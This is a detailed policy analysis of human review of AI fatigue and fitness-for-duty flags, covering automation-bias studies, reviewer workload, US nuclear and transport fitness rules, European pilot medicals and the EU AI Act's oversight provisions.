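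An earlier study, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023), found much larger effects. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggested ratings on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. *Augmentation or erosion?* cautions against applying these figures directly to practice, partly because the researchers simulated the AI. An error rate of 12 in 40 may also be high for a mammography product, but it is well below the rate under setting A, where three in four flags are wrong.

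Other research suggests a weaker effect. Of the studies covered by *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine found automation bias and four did not. The evidence was much weaker where experts did tasks that resembled their real work, and the survey suggests that participants in many other studies had little incentive to check the AI. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, found automation bias in its purest form in about 7% of cases. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial, found no systematic difference between the clinical notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help and those who didn't. That is evidence against wholesale copying, but the comparison did not test how physicians respond to wrong advice.

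Total harm depends on how often the system is wrong and how often people follow it. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings. In a tenth of those (12), pathologists adopted the AI's error and became less accurate. By contrast, participants in the pilot study *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, most of them nurses, accepted half of the incorrect recommendations.

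If reviewers in the control room accepted one in ten of setting A's 490 false alarms, they would confirm 49 wrong flags a month, or 245 if they accepted half. On average, the nurses trusted the incorrect recommendations less than the correct ones but still often accepted the incorrect ones, so a governance committee can't learn much by asking reviewers whether they trust the system. In an experiment with 223 dermatologists, cited in the same pilot study, participants relied rather little on AI. Reviewers who see false alarms all day might start to dismiss genuine flags, which experiments with mostly correct advice would not detect.

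### Tests of countermeasures

Having reviewers judge a case before they see the AI's opinion has a plausible rationale, but its effect on accuracy is unproven. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 US physicians up to six written cases and a customized version of the LLM GPT-4. Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, those who judged first scored 82%, and the score with conventional resources alone was 75%. The three-point difference between the two AI groups was not statistically significant, but the group that saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher on final diagnoses and next steps, a statistically significant difference.

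This result favours the AI-first order only where the AI is usually right. GPT-4 alone scored 87%, and the researchers inserted no deliberate errors. Even so, when physicians judged first and then saw the AI's opinion, their scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases but fell in 8%.

In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of radiography, participants gave an answer, saw feedback from an AI and could then change their minds. Correct feedback raised their accuracy by 13.4 points. Incorrect feedback lowered it by 4.8 points overall and by 9.6 among students, so answering first did not stop people from abandoning a correct answer. But the best reason to record a reviewer's first answer may be that it lets a checker see when the reviewer thought someone was fit, read the score and then confirmed the flag.

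The early record should include the reviewer's confidence. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* describes radiology residents who reassessed mammograms after seeing AI output. When they changed their confidence but not their rating, the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgment.

Everett and colleagues also found that an LLM can anchor on a clinician's opinion. In a sample of cases, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the model had received them first, and 3% when it hadn't. An employer that uses an LLM to summarize flagged cases should therefore not give it the reviewer's notes until both opinions are on file.

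Whether an AI explanation helps depends on its format. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested three kinds of GPT-4 output on 101 US radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 cases. Compared with no AI, a step-by-step explanation raised accuracy by 12.2 points. Neither a diagnosis without an explanation nor a ranked list of five possible diagnoses raised it significantly. Radiologists were also more likely to follow wrong advice when it came as a list. When the list's top diagnosis was wrong, they followed it in 63% to 80% of cases, depending on whether the accompanying explanation was correct.

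Step-by-step explanations look less useful as a defence against errors. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses 30% of the time with them and 25% to 31% of the time without any explanation. GPT-4 was also somewhat more accurate when it reasoned step by step. The radiologists' advantage with step-by-step explanations remained after Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether the advice was correct, but it was not significant in cases where the advice was equally right or wrong in all three formats. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomized experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the harm.

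Training did not prevent automation bias in the Pakistani trial. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on LLMs, including how to evaluate their output critically. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have reduced the bias without removing it. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends more practical training, in which clinicians rehearse with deliberately wrong recommendations. It also recommends an independent first assessment and a pause when the AI's recommendation conflicts with what the clinician finds at the bedside.

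Warnings attached to individual cases have had more success. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomized 72 physicians trained in AI, who assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained serious errors in three cases. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. That group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), but the design can't separate the effect of the general accuracy figure from that of the traffic light. The traffic light was based on the average rating of three other LLMs, so the physicians were checking one automated opinion against others, which works only as long as the models make different mistakes.

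Accountability has the weakest direct evidence. In an article by RSNA, the North American radiology society, Dratsch suggested that making users feel accountable for their decisions could reduce automation bias, but his experiment did not test this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says only that the size and persistence of the bias appear to vary with accountability, among other factors. The effect probably depends on what reviewers are held accountable for. A reviewer who expects blame for clearing someone who later causes an accident, but none for confirming a false alarm, has good reason to confirm every flag.

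### When overrides make decisions worse

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) points out that human oversight can introduce errors of its own. This complicates the assumption made so far that reviewers should resist the system more often. The paper distinguishes detecting the system's errors from a more demanding goal, synergy, in which people also leave correct outputs alone, and people and system together do better than either would alone.

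Physicians working with an LLM do not reliably outperform the LLM alone. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), 50 physicians diagnosed written cases with or without an LLM. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the median scores as 76% with the LLM and 74% without it, a difference that was not significant. The LLM alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians may have rejected good advice or, as others have proposed, may not have known how to prompt the model for it. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians using the tailored tool did neither significantly better nor significantly worse than the AI alone. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, a meta-analysis by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), likewise found that people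 working with an LLM did not always outperform the LLM alone, though it called the evidence preliminary.

In the trials by Goh and by Everett, the physician and the LLM worked from the same written case. Overrides are most likely to do harm in that situation, when the reviewer is less accurate than the system and has no further evidence. These results count against a review that consists of rereading the system's data. They don't show that a proper fitness review would make matters worse, because a clinician who examines the flagged person has further evidence.

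Even a fairly accurate reviewer can do harm if misses are very costly. Suppose a reviewer in the control room correctly classifies 80% of the impaired people and 80% of the fit people among those flagged. Of setting A's 650 flags, the reviewer would overturn 392 false alarms and 32 correct flags:

| Per 10,000 shifts | Setting A, every flag upheld | Setting A, with this reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Impaired people left on duty | 40 | 72 |
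| Fit people kept off duty | 490 | 98 |
| Total cost if a miss equals 20 false alarms | 1,290 | 1,538 |

The review reduces total harm only if a miss is less than 12.25 times as bad as a false alarm (32M < 392F). If a miss is 20 times as bad, the employer would do better to uphold every flag, because about 7.5% of the people this reviewer clears are impaired, and clearing them reduces harm only if that share is below about 5%.

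The reviewer should therefore demand stronger evidence before clearing anyone. A reviewer who recognized 95% of the impaired people and cleared only half of the fit ones would reduce the total to 1,205. This reviewer would overturn far fewer flags (253 instead of 424) and be more useful to this employer, although 245 fit people a month would still lose a shift.

### The time that 650 flags take

The hours needed each month are the number of flags multiplied by the minutes per review, divided by 60:

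| Minutes per flag | Setting A (650 flags) | Setting B (218 flags) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 54 hours | 18 hours |
| 11 | 119 hours | 40 hours |
| 30 | 325 hours | 109 hours |

Five minutes allows for a glance at the record and a short phone call. Thirty might cover an examination, both judgments and written reasons. The middle row is roughly the time physicians needed per case in the trial by Everett and colleagues, where they had no patient to examine. In that trial, judging first added 92 seconds per case, excluding physicians who had not followed the instructions. For 650 flags a month, that would add about 17 hours. At 30 minutes per flag, reviewers would spend 325 hours a month, 245 of them on people who are fit to work.

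*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) expresses the limit as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items to review, L is the time each one needs and C is the reviewers' available time. Suppose the control room has 650 flags a month that need 30 minutes each, and one clinician with 130 hours a month for reviews. V × L is 325 hours, so C covers only 40% of the need. Either 390 flags go without a review or the clinician spends 12 minutes on each of the 650. The employer would need two and a half such clinicians to give every flag 30 minutes, and they would have to cover nights, when fatigue flags are likely to be most common.

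Shorter reviews are usually worse. Naito cites research on patent examiners, who get less time per application when they are promoted. They then search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid. Granting is the lenient decision for an examiner, but a rushed clinical reviewer would lean towards confirming a flag if overturning it takes more paperwork, or towards clearing it if the control room is short of staff.

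Experiments on time pressure have had mixed results. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, though the study had few cases of it. Time pressure did seem to make the resulting errors more severe. *What's the Difference?* describes an experiment on false confirmation in which time pressure weakened the effect.

Naito calls the capacity limit an uncalibrated hypothesis and applies it mainly to fields such as patents, where anyone can submit more work. It does not cover diagnosis by a fixed medical staff, because the institution controls the caseload and can add reviewers. The same is true of an employer that monitors its own staff. The employer can hire clinicians, change rosters so that fewer people arrive tired, or ask the committee to reconsider the threshold.

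Until one of those changes takes effect, the employer needs a rule for flags that nobody has time to review. The employer could keep the flagged person off duty for that shift and log the case as unreviewed. If reviewers instead speed up to clear the queue, the records will still show 650 signed decisions, and the committee will have no sign that it needs more clinicians.

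## Who checks the reviewers under nuclear and transport rules

Someone else has to notice when overloaded reviewers sign decisions they haven't properly considered. US law offers three partial models, because clinicians and supervisors have long had to judge whether transport workers, nuclear weapons staff and reactor operators are fit for duty. European rules for pilots offer a useful comparison.

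| Regime | First reviewer | Who checks the reviewer | What the checker can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| US transport drug testing | Medical review officer | A certification board and the Department of Transportation (DOT) | Refuse certification, inspect records, exclude the officer |
| Human Reliability Program of the US Department of Energy (DOE) | Designated physician and psychologist | Site medical director | Investigate and suspend them |
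| US commercial reactors | Clinician, or a supervisor for fatigue | The plant's auditors and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | Inspect records and require corrections |
| European pilot medicals | Aero-medical examiner | The licensing authority and its medical assessor | Point out errors, suspend or revoke the examiner's certificate |

The US nuclear and transport rules developed before employers had AI-set thresholds to review. They provide more thorough checks on whether reviewers are qualified and honest than on whether their decisions are right, and they mostly rest on the assumption that someone else has validated the test.

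### Transport drug testing

When a laboratory reports a drug in a worker's specimen, a physician called the medical review officer decides whether there is a legitimate medical explanation, such as a prescription. The federal rule, Part 40, set out in eCFR's *Medical Review Officers and the Verification Process*, normally requires the officer to speak to the worker before confirming a positive result. The officer's staff may arrange the conversation but must not ask for medical information. The officer can confirm the result without an interview only if the worker declines one, fails to call within 72 hours of being told to, or cannot be reached for ten days. A worker who was too ill to respond has 60 days to say so, and the officer may then reopen the case.

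An outside board checks the officer's knowledge. Before starting, the officer must have a medical licence and clinical experience of substance abuse disorders, complete a training course and pass the board's examination. The officer must repeat the training and examination every five years, and DOT agencies and employers can ask for proof. The examination tests knowledge of the rules, but an officer who passes could still confirm every positive result after a two-minute phone call.

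Part 40 also protects the officer's independence, mainly from the laboratory. The officer may not have a relationship with the employer's laboratory that creates or appears to create a conflict of interest, and may not profit from the employer's choice of laboratory. Employers and their contractors may not obstruct the officer's access to DOT or retaliate against an officer who discusses testing problems with it. But that wording does not cover an employer that replaces an officer for overturning too many results. The officer can even be on the employer's payroll, as in the eCFR's example of one "employed directly by a company".

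To limit pressure from the employer, Part 40 controls what the employer learns and when. Unless the employer has a waiver to stand people down early, the officer must not reveal a positive result until the review is finished. With a waiver, the employer learns of an unconfirmed result but not, for example, which drug the laboratory found. Fitness-for-duty systems often notify the employer before any review. AlertMeter notifies the supervisor directly, so a clinician who later clears the worker has to contradict what the supervisor already believes. Early notice may be necessary for fatigue, which can cause an accident within the hour, but the employer then needs other ways to protect the clinician from pressure.

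#### The 5% re-review

The officer's staff can process negative results, but according to eCFR, the officer must personally review at least 5% of the forms they handle each quarter, including every one that needed correction. The officer does not have to review more than 500 negative results in a quarter. The officer compares the custody form, which tracks the specimen, with the laboratory result and the report sent to the employer. The officer must correct any errors, initial the forms and keep them where DOT agencies can retrieve them.

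How much this catches depends on the size of the office. Suppose staff overlook an error in one form in 200, and the officer picks forms at random:

| Forms handled in a quarter | Forms re-reviewed | Chance of finding at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | About 23% |
| 10,000 | 500 | About 92% |
| 100,000 | 500 | About 92% |

The cap therefore does less harm than one might expect, at least for detecting a widespread fault, and small offices get the weakest check. A bigger problem is that Part 40 does not require the forms to be chosen at random. Forms that needed correction count towards the 5%, so an office that corrected one form in 20 could meet its quota using only forms in which staff had already noticed a problem.

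If the invented control room adopted the same rule, it would re-review 500 of its roughly 28,000 unflagged results each quarter. About two of those 500 would involve an impaired person. The re-reviewer could not recognize either, because the paperwork would correctly show that the system had issued no flag. Comparing documents can catch clerical mistakes, but finding a missed impairment requires new evidence about the person.

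The 5% rule also covers only the staff's work. No equivalent rule requires anyone to check a sample of the officer's own decisions on positive results. DOT agencies can inspect the officer's records, and the department can exclude an officer from its testing programme for serious violations. A worker can request a retest of the specimen at a second laboratory, but this checks the first laboratory's analysis, not the officer's judgment.

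#### What the officer need not check

The officer must make sure that the forms agree and that the laboratory's certifying scientist signed them. The officer need not examine the laboratory's internal custody records, and nobody may cancel a test because the officer didn't examine them. This division is reasonable because federal inspectors visit each certified laboratory twice a year, according to a proposed rule from the NRC (2026), and federal rules fix the concentration that counts as positive.

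No such inspectors check an AI-set threshold, and it may have no fixed cutoff. A clinical reviewer who copied the medical review officer's procedure would look for an innocent explanation of each flag and never ask whether the threshold was sensible. The reviewer may also have nothing to explain, because a fatigue flag under setting A is wrong three times in four, whereas the officer starts from a confirmed laboratory result, which establishes that a drug was present.

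### The Human Reliability Program

DOE's programme covers people who work with nuclear explosives or have access to the most sensitive quantities of nuclear material. Under the rule, Part 712, which appears in eCFR's *Human Reliability Program*, each person must pass four reviews at least every 12 months:

- a supervisor considers what they know about the person's conduct and reliability;
- a physician and a psychologist carry out a medical assessment;
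- a management official evaluates the results, including random drug and alcohol tests;
- a security specialist reviews the personnel security file.

One careless reviewer is therefore less likely to keep an unfit person in the job. The reviews are separate but not fully independent, since the management official works from the supervisor's and clinicians' findings. If a supervisor and a physician both relied on the same AI score, their findings would look to the official like two independent opinions.

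The clinical reviewers, called the designated physician and the designated psychologist, may not assess anyone until the employer supplies an analysis of the tasks in that person's job. This rule is worth copying because it makes the clinician judge fitness for particular duties instead of general health.

#### The site medical director

The site occupational medical director, who runs the site's medical programme, nominates both clinicians. The head of DOE's environment, health, safety and security office reviews their qualifications and must agree before the site's Manager, its senior federal official, can approve them. Every two years, the medical director must renominate them and submit an evaluation of their performance and copies of their current licences.

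The medical director must investigate any report that either clinician is performing badly, and can suspend them from the programme. If the director suspends a clinician, the director must send headquarters the reasons and supporting documents. The two clinicians must also immediately report certain problems of their own, including action against their licences, criminal charges, treatment for alcohol or drug problems, and any health condition that might affect their work.

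In the eCFR, Part 712 sets no comparable checks on the medical director. It names nobody to evaluate the director every two years or to investigate complaints about the director's own work. The closest thing is an annual report on the site's medical activity, which the director writes and sends to headquarters through the Manager. Because the director writes it, the report is unlikely to reveal the director's own mistakes. Headquarters is responsible for quality assurance across DOE's medical programmes, and other DOE directives or a site's contract may add further checks.

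The medical director also normally receives the completed assessments and makes the recommendation to management. If a site's clinicians had been too lenient for years, the person responsible for investigating them would be the one who had nominated them, supervised them and based recommendations on their work. An employer that copies this regime should keep the power to investigate and suspend, but give it to someone who has no part in individual cases.

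#### The hearing

Workers who permanently lose their certification can seek a review from outside the site. According to the eCFR, a worker has 20 working days to ask for either reconsideration by the Manager or a hearing before an administrative judge from DOE's Office of Hearings and Appeals. At the hearing, the worker can bring a lawyer, call witnesses and cross-examine. Either the worker or the Manager can then ask a DOE Under Secretary to review the judge's decision.

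The worker must show that the revocation was "clearly erroneous" or that extraordinary circumstances justify recertification, and the judge must resolve any doubt in favour of safety and security. If reviewers applied this standard literally in the control room, where a flagged person has about a 25% probability of being impaired, they would confirm nearly every flag and keep up to 490 fit people a month off duty. The standard may be right for nuclear weapons, but it implies that leaving an impaired person on duty is many times worse than removing a fit one, and Part 712 doesn't state how many times worse.

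Part 712 provides no hearing after a temporary removal, the closest equivalent to a stand-down, and sets no maximum length for one. The worker receives written notice within five business days, and removal is not in itself a reason to cut pay or benefits. Protecting pay reduces the financial harm of a false alarm to the worker, but it doesn't show whether the flag was correct.

Hearings can reveal reviewers who are too strict, because the people they remove have a reason to complain, but nobody asks for a hearing after being wrongly certified as fit. An employer that judged its reviewers by the number of successful appeals would therefore push them towards leniency and learn nothing about how often they clear unfit staff.

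Part 712 includes one check on instruments, which is that the headquarters office must approve the psychological test that sites use. The office could in principle approve an AI scoring system in the same way, but the rule has no procedure for an instrument whose threshold changes after approval. In a hearing, the judge could subpoena the baseline and software version used to flag a worker, if the employer had kept them.

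### Commercial reactors

Part 26 of the NRC's regulations covers drug and alcohol testing and fatigue at nuclear power plants. A medical review officer reviews drug tests, much as in transport. If a worker appears impaired or potentially disqualifying information emerges, a qualified professional makes a determination of fitness. For fatigue, the first reviewer can be a supervisor. A supervisor may also have to assess a worker before the plant waives a limit on working hours. Supervisors know how the worker normally behaves, but they may also need someone to fill a shift.

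Section 26.189 bars both the worker and the plant from seeking a second determination of fitness once a professional has made one, although the same professional can revise it in light of new information. The rule prevents people from looking for a more convenient opinion, but it also removes the most direct way to check whether the first one was right.

The remaining checks cover the programme as a whole. The plant must audit it at least every two years, using people independent of its management, and the NRC inspects it and receives annual performance data. Reviewers' own fitness is also checked. The NRC explains that medical review officers come under the plant's behavioural observation programme while on site, and that staff who run the fitness programme are subject to random drug testing. A reviewer can pass these fitness checks and still accept every flag without thinking.

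Random testing comes closest to a search for missed cases, because it includes people nobody suspects. Moltzen (2026), in *Nuclear Plants Reported More Than 1,100 Drug or Alcohol Testing Violations*, describes a reactor operator at the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee who took a random test on 17 July 2025. He performed licensed duties two days later, and on 28 July the laboratory reported cocaine metabolites well above the federal cutoff. No supervisor had identified a reason to test him. Random fatigue tests would be harder to arrange, because no laboratory can measure fatigue in a stored specimen, but the principle of examining some people who have not been flagged still applies.

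#### The June 2026 proposal

On 26 June 2026, the NRC proposed to relax several of these checks as part of a wider rule on nuclear security. It was acting on an executive order from May 2025 that told it to cut unnecessary regulatory burdens. These three changes bear most directly on who checks the reviewers and their tests:

| Proposed change | The NRC's main reason | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
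| End annual fatigue reports to the NRC | Waivers of the hours limits are few and falling | Records at the plant, open to inspection |
| End plants' annual audits of certified laboratories | Federal inspectors already visit twice a year | Federal inspections and blind samples |
| Allow more remote assessments | Video technology has improved and could speed up decisions | A trained person in the room with the worker |

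**Fatigue reports.** The NRC says the decline in waivers since 2009 demonstrates that the hours limits have worked. The decline suggests that plants rarely need to exceed the limits, but it provides little evidence about whether supervisors correctly judged the workers they assessed, or about people who were exhausted despite working permitted hours. In an older justification for collecting Part 26 data, including the fatigue reports, the NRC wrote that the information enabled "effective and efficient regulatory oversight".

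Without annual reports, inspectors could still read the records at each plant, but they would have to go and look for them. Annual reports make it easy to compare plants, which is one of the few ways an outsider could notice a drifting threshold. If one plant's flags fell by two-thirds, as in a move from setting A to setting B, a regulator with figures from 50 plants would have more reason than the plant's own managers to ask what had changed. The existing reports would not be enough for this because they cover waivers and fatigue management, not an AI system's flags, but they are a better starting point than no reports.

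The case for ending laboratory audits is stronger, because plants and federal inspectors examine the same laboratories. The NRC also relies on blind samples, which plants send to laboratories disguised as workers' specimens. Every year these samples reveal unsatisfactory work, including false negatives, despite the twice-yearly inspections. The causes have included scientists who did not follow procedures, badly formulated reagents and problems with equipment maintenance.

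This supports the NRC's confidence in blind samples and shows that inspections alone miss things. The NRC's explanation leaves out an important figure, which is how often plants' own audits find a fault that both other checks have missed. The proposal would also reduce the minimum number of blind samples a plant sends in its first 90 days with a new laboratory from 30 to 10. The NRC would also confirm that a company may calculate its quarterly minimum across all its plants. A company with six plants, each sending 300 specimens a quarter, would then need 18 blind samples instead of the 60 required if it counted each plant separately. The NRC considers this sufficient because many plants share a few laboratories, so each laboratory would still receive plenty of samples.

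Plants would no longer have to audit laboratories but would keep the right to inspect them. The NRC doesn't regulate the laboratories, so it requires plants to write this right into their contracts, including for unannounced visits by the plant or the NRC. An employer can demand similar access from the vendor of a fitness-for-duty system. The federal inspectors are harder for an employer to replace, and without them an annual audit of the vendor would not be redundant.

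**Remote assessments.** Part 26 currently prohibits professionals from using video to determine a worker's fitness after signs of possible impairment (a "for cause" determination). Only plants licensed under the newest reactor rules may assess fatigue remotely. The NRC points out that clinicians already use video for other fitness evaluations. Someone trained to recognize impairment would have to be with the worker to notice what a camera can't convey, such as the smell of alcohol.

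Video would let a clinician see someone flagged in the control room at night within minutes. But the clinician would depend on the supporting person for part of the evidence, and the NRC's explanation requires that person to be trained but not independent. Everyone in a plant's fitness programme receives the training, so the supporting person could be a colleague who would have to cover the shift if the flagged person were sent home. If the clinician could also see the AI score, it might be the most detailed evidence available. An employer could reduce these risks by hiding the score at first, as in any other review, and by choosing a supporting person from another team.

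The proposal would also change what a medical review officer must find before reporting a positive result. At present, when a worker has taken someone else's prescription drug, the officer reports a positive result only if an examination also finds clinical evidence of drug abuse. The proposal would make the worker's admission enough. The NRC says this would match other federal testing programmes and let plants deal with known concerns more efficiently. It would also remove one of the few points at which the officer must look for evidence in the worker's body and behaviour.

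#### Objections and current status

Published objections have focused on other parts of the proposal. Moltzen reports that New York State opposed cutting the random testing rate from 50% to 25% a year for most of the plant companies' own employees. Licensed reactor operators, security staff and contractors would stay at 50%. New York argued that the NRC had not provided "a substantive analysis" of the effects. The International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers, a trade union, also criticized the changes.

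The NRC bases the cut on about 35 years of data, in which contractors tested positive two to three times as often as plant employees. These data are good evidence that the groups differ but weaker evidence about what would happen at a lower testing rate, since the existing rate may have deterred some drug use. According to Moltzen, plants reported 1,174 failed tests in 2025, the most in five years, and a record 293 attempts to cheat.

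The Daily Record's *US nuclear power regulator proposes changing rule protecting people from radiation* (2026) reports that the Union of Concerned Scientists, a science advocacy group, objected to the plant-security changes, saying they would "dramatically weaken" protection against terrorist attacks. McGuire, writing for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which promotes advanced reactors, welcomed the flexibility in the security framework. The three changes to fatigue reports, laboratory audits and remote assessments have attracted little public argument, perhaps because they occupy a few pages of a very long rule.

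For the whole rule, the NRC estimates net savings of $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate, nearly all of them for the industry. That estimate includes the physical security changes, so it doesn't show how much plants would save by dropping any one check on reviewers or laboratories.

Comments closed on 27 July 2026, and the rule was still a proposal in September. In an earlier schedule, the NRC planned to publish the final version on 23 November 2026. A September timeline from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) lists 12 January 2027, apparently for the same step. Until a final rule takes effect, plants must still send fatigue reports and audit their laboratories.

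### Pilot medicals in Europe

European aviation comes closer to checking the clinical decisions themselves. Under the EU's aircrew regulation, No 1178/2011, an aero-medical examiner assesses a pilot and in most cases decides whether to issue a medical certificate. The examiner sends a report to the licensing authority, which must appoint at least one medical assessor, a physician with experience in aviation medicine. The authority must have a process for reviewing these reports and telling examiners about their mistakes, and a procedure for consulting independent medical experts on borderline and disputed cases.

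The authority can limit, suspend or revoke an examiner's certificate. Otherwise the certificate lasts three years, and to keep it the examiner must take refresher training and carry out at least ten examinations a year. Unlike a written test every five years, the annual minimum gives the authority some recent work to judge.

Examiners also report on the pilots they pass, so the European medical assessor can notice someone who should have failed. DOE's medical director also sees favourable assessments, but then makes the recommendation based on them. The European assessor reviews the examiner's work from outside the practice, which makes it easier to disagree.

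The assessor still works mainly from what the examiner wrote. If a pilot conceals a symptom and the examiner misses it, the report will look normal. Commercial pilots have these medicals only once or twice a year, while a fitness-for-duty system may score them before every shift. An airline that wanted the same protection for its daily flags would have to send cases to an outside physician far more often, and include some pilots the system had cleared.

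## What AI and data protection law requires of reviewers

European aviation authorities read their examiners' reports, but most employers answer to no comparable authority. In the EU, two general laws partly fill this gap. The AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) regulates the use of personal data. Both give human reviewers a role in some automated decisions, but neither expressly requires anyone to check how well the reviewers perform it. The AI Act's oversight duties also may not apply to a fatigue monitor.

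### When a fitness monitor counts as high-risk

The oversight duties apply only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes employment and critical infrastructure, or because it is part of a regulated product such as a medical device.

The employment entry covers systems meant for decisions about promotion, dismissal or the terms of someone's work. It also covers systems meant to allocate tasks by personal traits, or to monitor or evaluate performance and behaviour. A system that leads to stand-downs seems to fit. But the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would exclude systems that employers use "purely and exclusively for medical and safety reasons", even if they measure fatigue or heart rate.

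It is unclear whether that exclusion still applies when a worker is stood down without pay. The European Commission also writes that a temporary removal from work may change the terms of employment, and that frequent suspensions from a work platform can resemble dismissal. The exclusion would clearly not apply if the employer also used the scores to decide promotions or discipline. The employer might then also take on the vendor's legal duties, because the Act treats anyone who gives a system a new, high-risk purpose as its provider.

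The critical infrastructure entry covers only safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Air traffic control and railways are not on the list, and the Commission excludes nuclear energy production. A fatigue monitor at an electricity company would be covered only if it directly protected the physical integrity of the grid and the government had designated the company as critical. The Commission considers a tool that only warns grid operators of a likely outage too indirect, so a tool that warns of the operators' own fatigue probably is too. But the Commission accepts a translation tool for transport control centres because clear communication contributes to safety, and a vendor could cite that example to argue that a fatigue monitor qualifies.

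A regulated product is high-risk if the AI is the product or a safety component of it, and an outside body must assess the product. A test sold to diagnose sleep disorders would probably meet both conditions as a medical device. A test sold only to show whether someone is alert enough to work might not be a medical device. Drowsiness warnings built into lorries come under vehicle law, and the Act's article on human oversight does not apply to them directly.

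#### The ban on inferring emotions

Since February 2025, the Act has banned AI systems that infer emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons. Fatigue monitoring doesn't need the exception, because the Act's recitals class fatigue as a physical state and give systems that detect it in pilots and drivers as an example. A system that also infers anger or anxiety from a controller's voice does need the exception. In guidelines from February 2025, the Commission read the exception narrowly and said it doesn't cover general monitoring of stress at work. Annex III also lists emotion recognition, so adding it could make a product high-risk even where the exception allows it.

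#### Why adding a reviewer does not change the classification

In the Commission's view, a high-risk system remains high-risk even if a clinician signs each decision, because a reviewer doesn't change what the system is for. The employment entry also covers decisions that a person formally makes while relying significantly on the system's output. One of the Commission's examples of a high-risk system is used by a ride-hailing platform where people formally oversee drivers' pay, but appeals rarely change anything.

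The Act exempts some Annex III systems that do only narrow procedural or preparatory work. These exemptions never apply to a system that profiles people, and profiling includes evaluating someone's health, reliability or performance at work. A fitness score is such an evaluation, so a fitness monitor that falls under Annex III does not qualify for them.

The profiling rule can also apply to checkers. The Commission would exempt software that detects bias in anonymized records of past hiring decisions, but not software that evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. A checker who used AI to profile named clinicians by how they handle flags might therefore be running a second high-risk system. Calculating each clinician's override rate in a spreadsheet would not raise this problem, because a spreadsheet is not an AI system.

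#### Status and dates

The Commission published the guidelines as a draft on 19 May 2026. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), an article by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, the consultation ran until 23 July and the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. News coverage up to mid-September showed no sign that it had.

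The duties are not yet in force. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them, as the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* explains. The start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The Data Protection Report (2026), a law firm's blog, advises employers to check now that vendor contracts running past December 2027 protect them.

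Some systems may be exempt from the duties for longer. The Act covers systems already on the market only if their design later changes significantly, and the European Commission's draft still gives the original cut-off date of 2 August 2026. If an AI system sets the threshold, someone would have to decide whether retraining it counts as a significant change. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

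### What the Act requires of vendors and employers

Article 14 tells vendors to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Its fourth paragraph, which appears in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the official online text, lists five things that reviewers must be able to do "as appropriate and proportionate":

| Point | The reviewer must be able to | In the invented control room |
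|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice malfunctions | Reviewers know that about three in four flags under setting A are wrong |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Reviewers know that a flag may sway their judgment |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Nobody reads 95% specificity as a 95% chance that a flagged person is impaired |
| (d) | Disregard, override or reverse the output | A clinician can clear a flag |
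| (e) | Intervene or stop the system safely | Someone can switch it off at 3 a.m. and use another safeguard |

Points (a) and (c) are the most useful to an employer, because they give it grounds to demand error rates and an explanation of the score from the vendor. Point (b) is weaker, since a reviewer can know about automation bias and still give in to it, as the trained physicians in Pakistan did. A system could satisfy point (d) by providing a button, even if nobody ever pressed it. All five points concern what reviewers can do, so a system could meet them while its reviewers confirmed all 650 flags every month. The points also do little about the 40 misses, which look like normal results on the screen.

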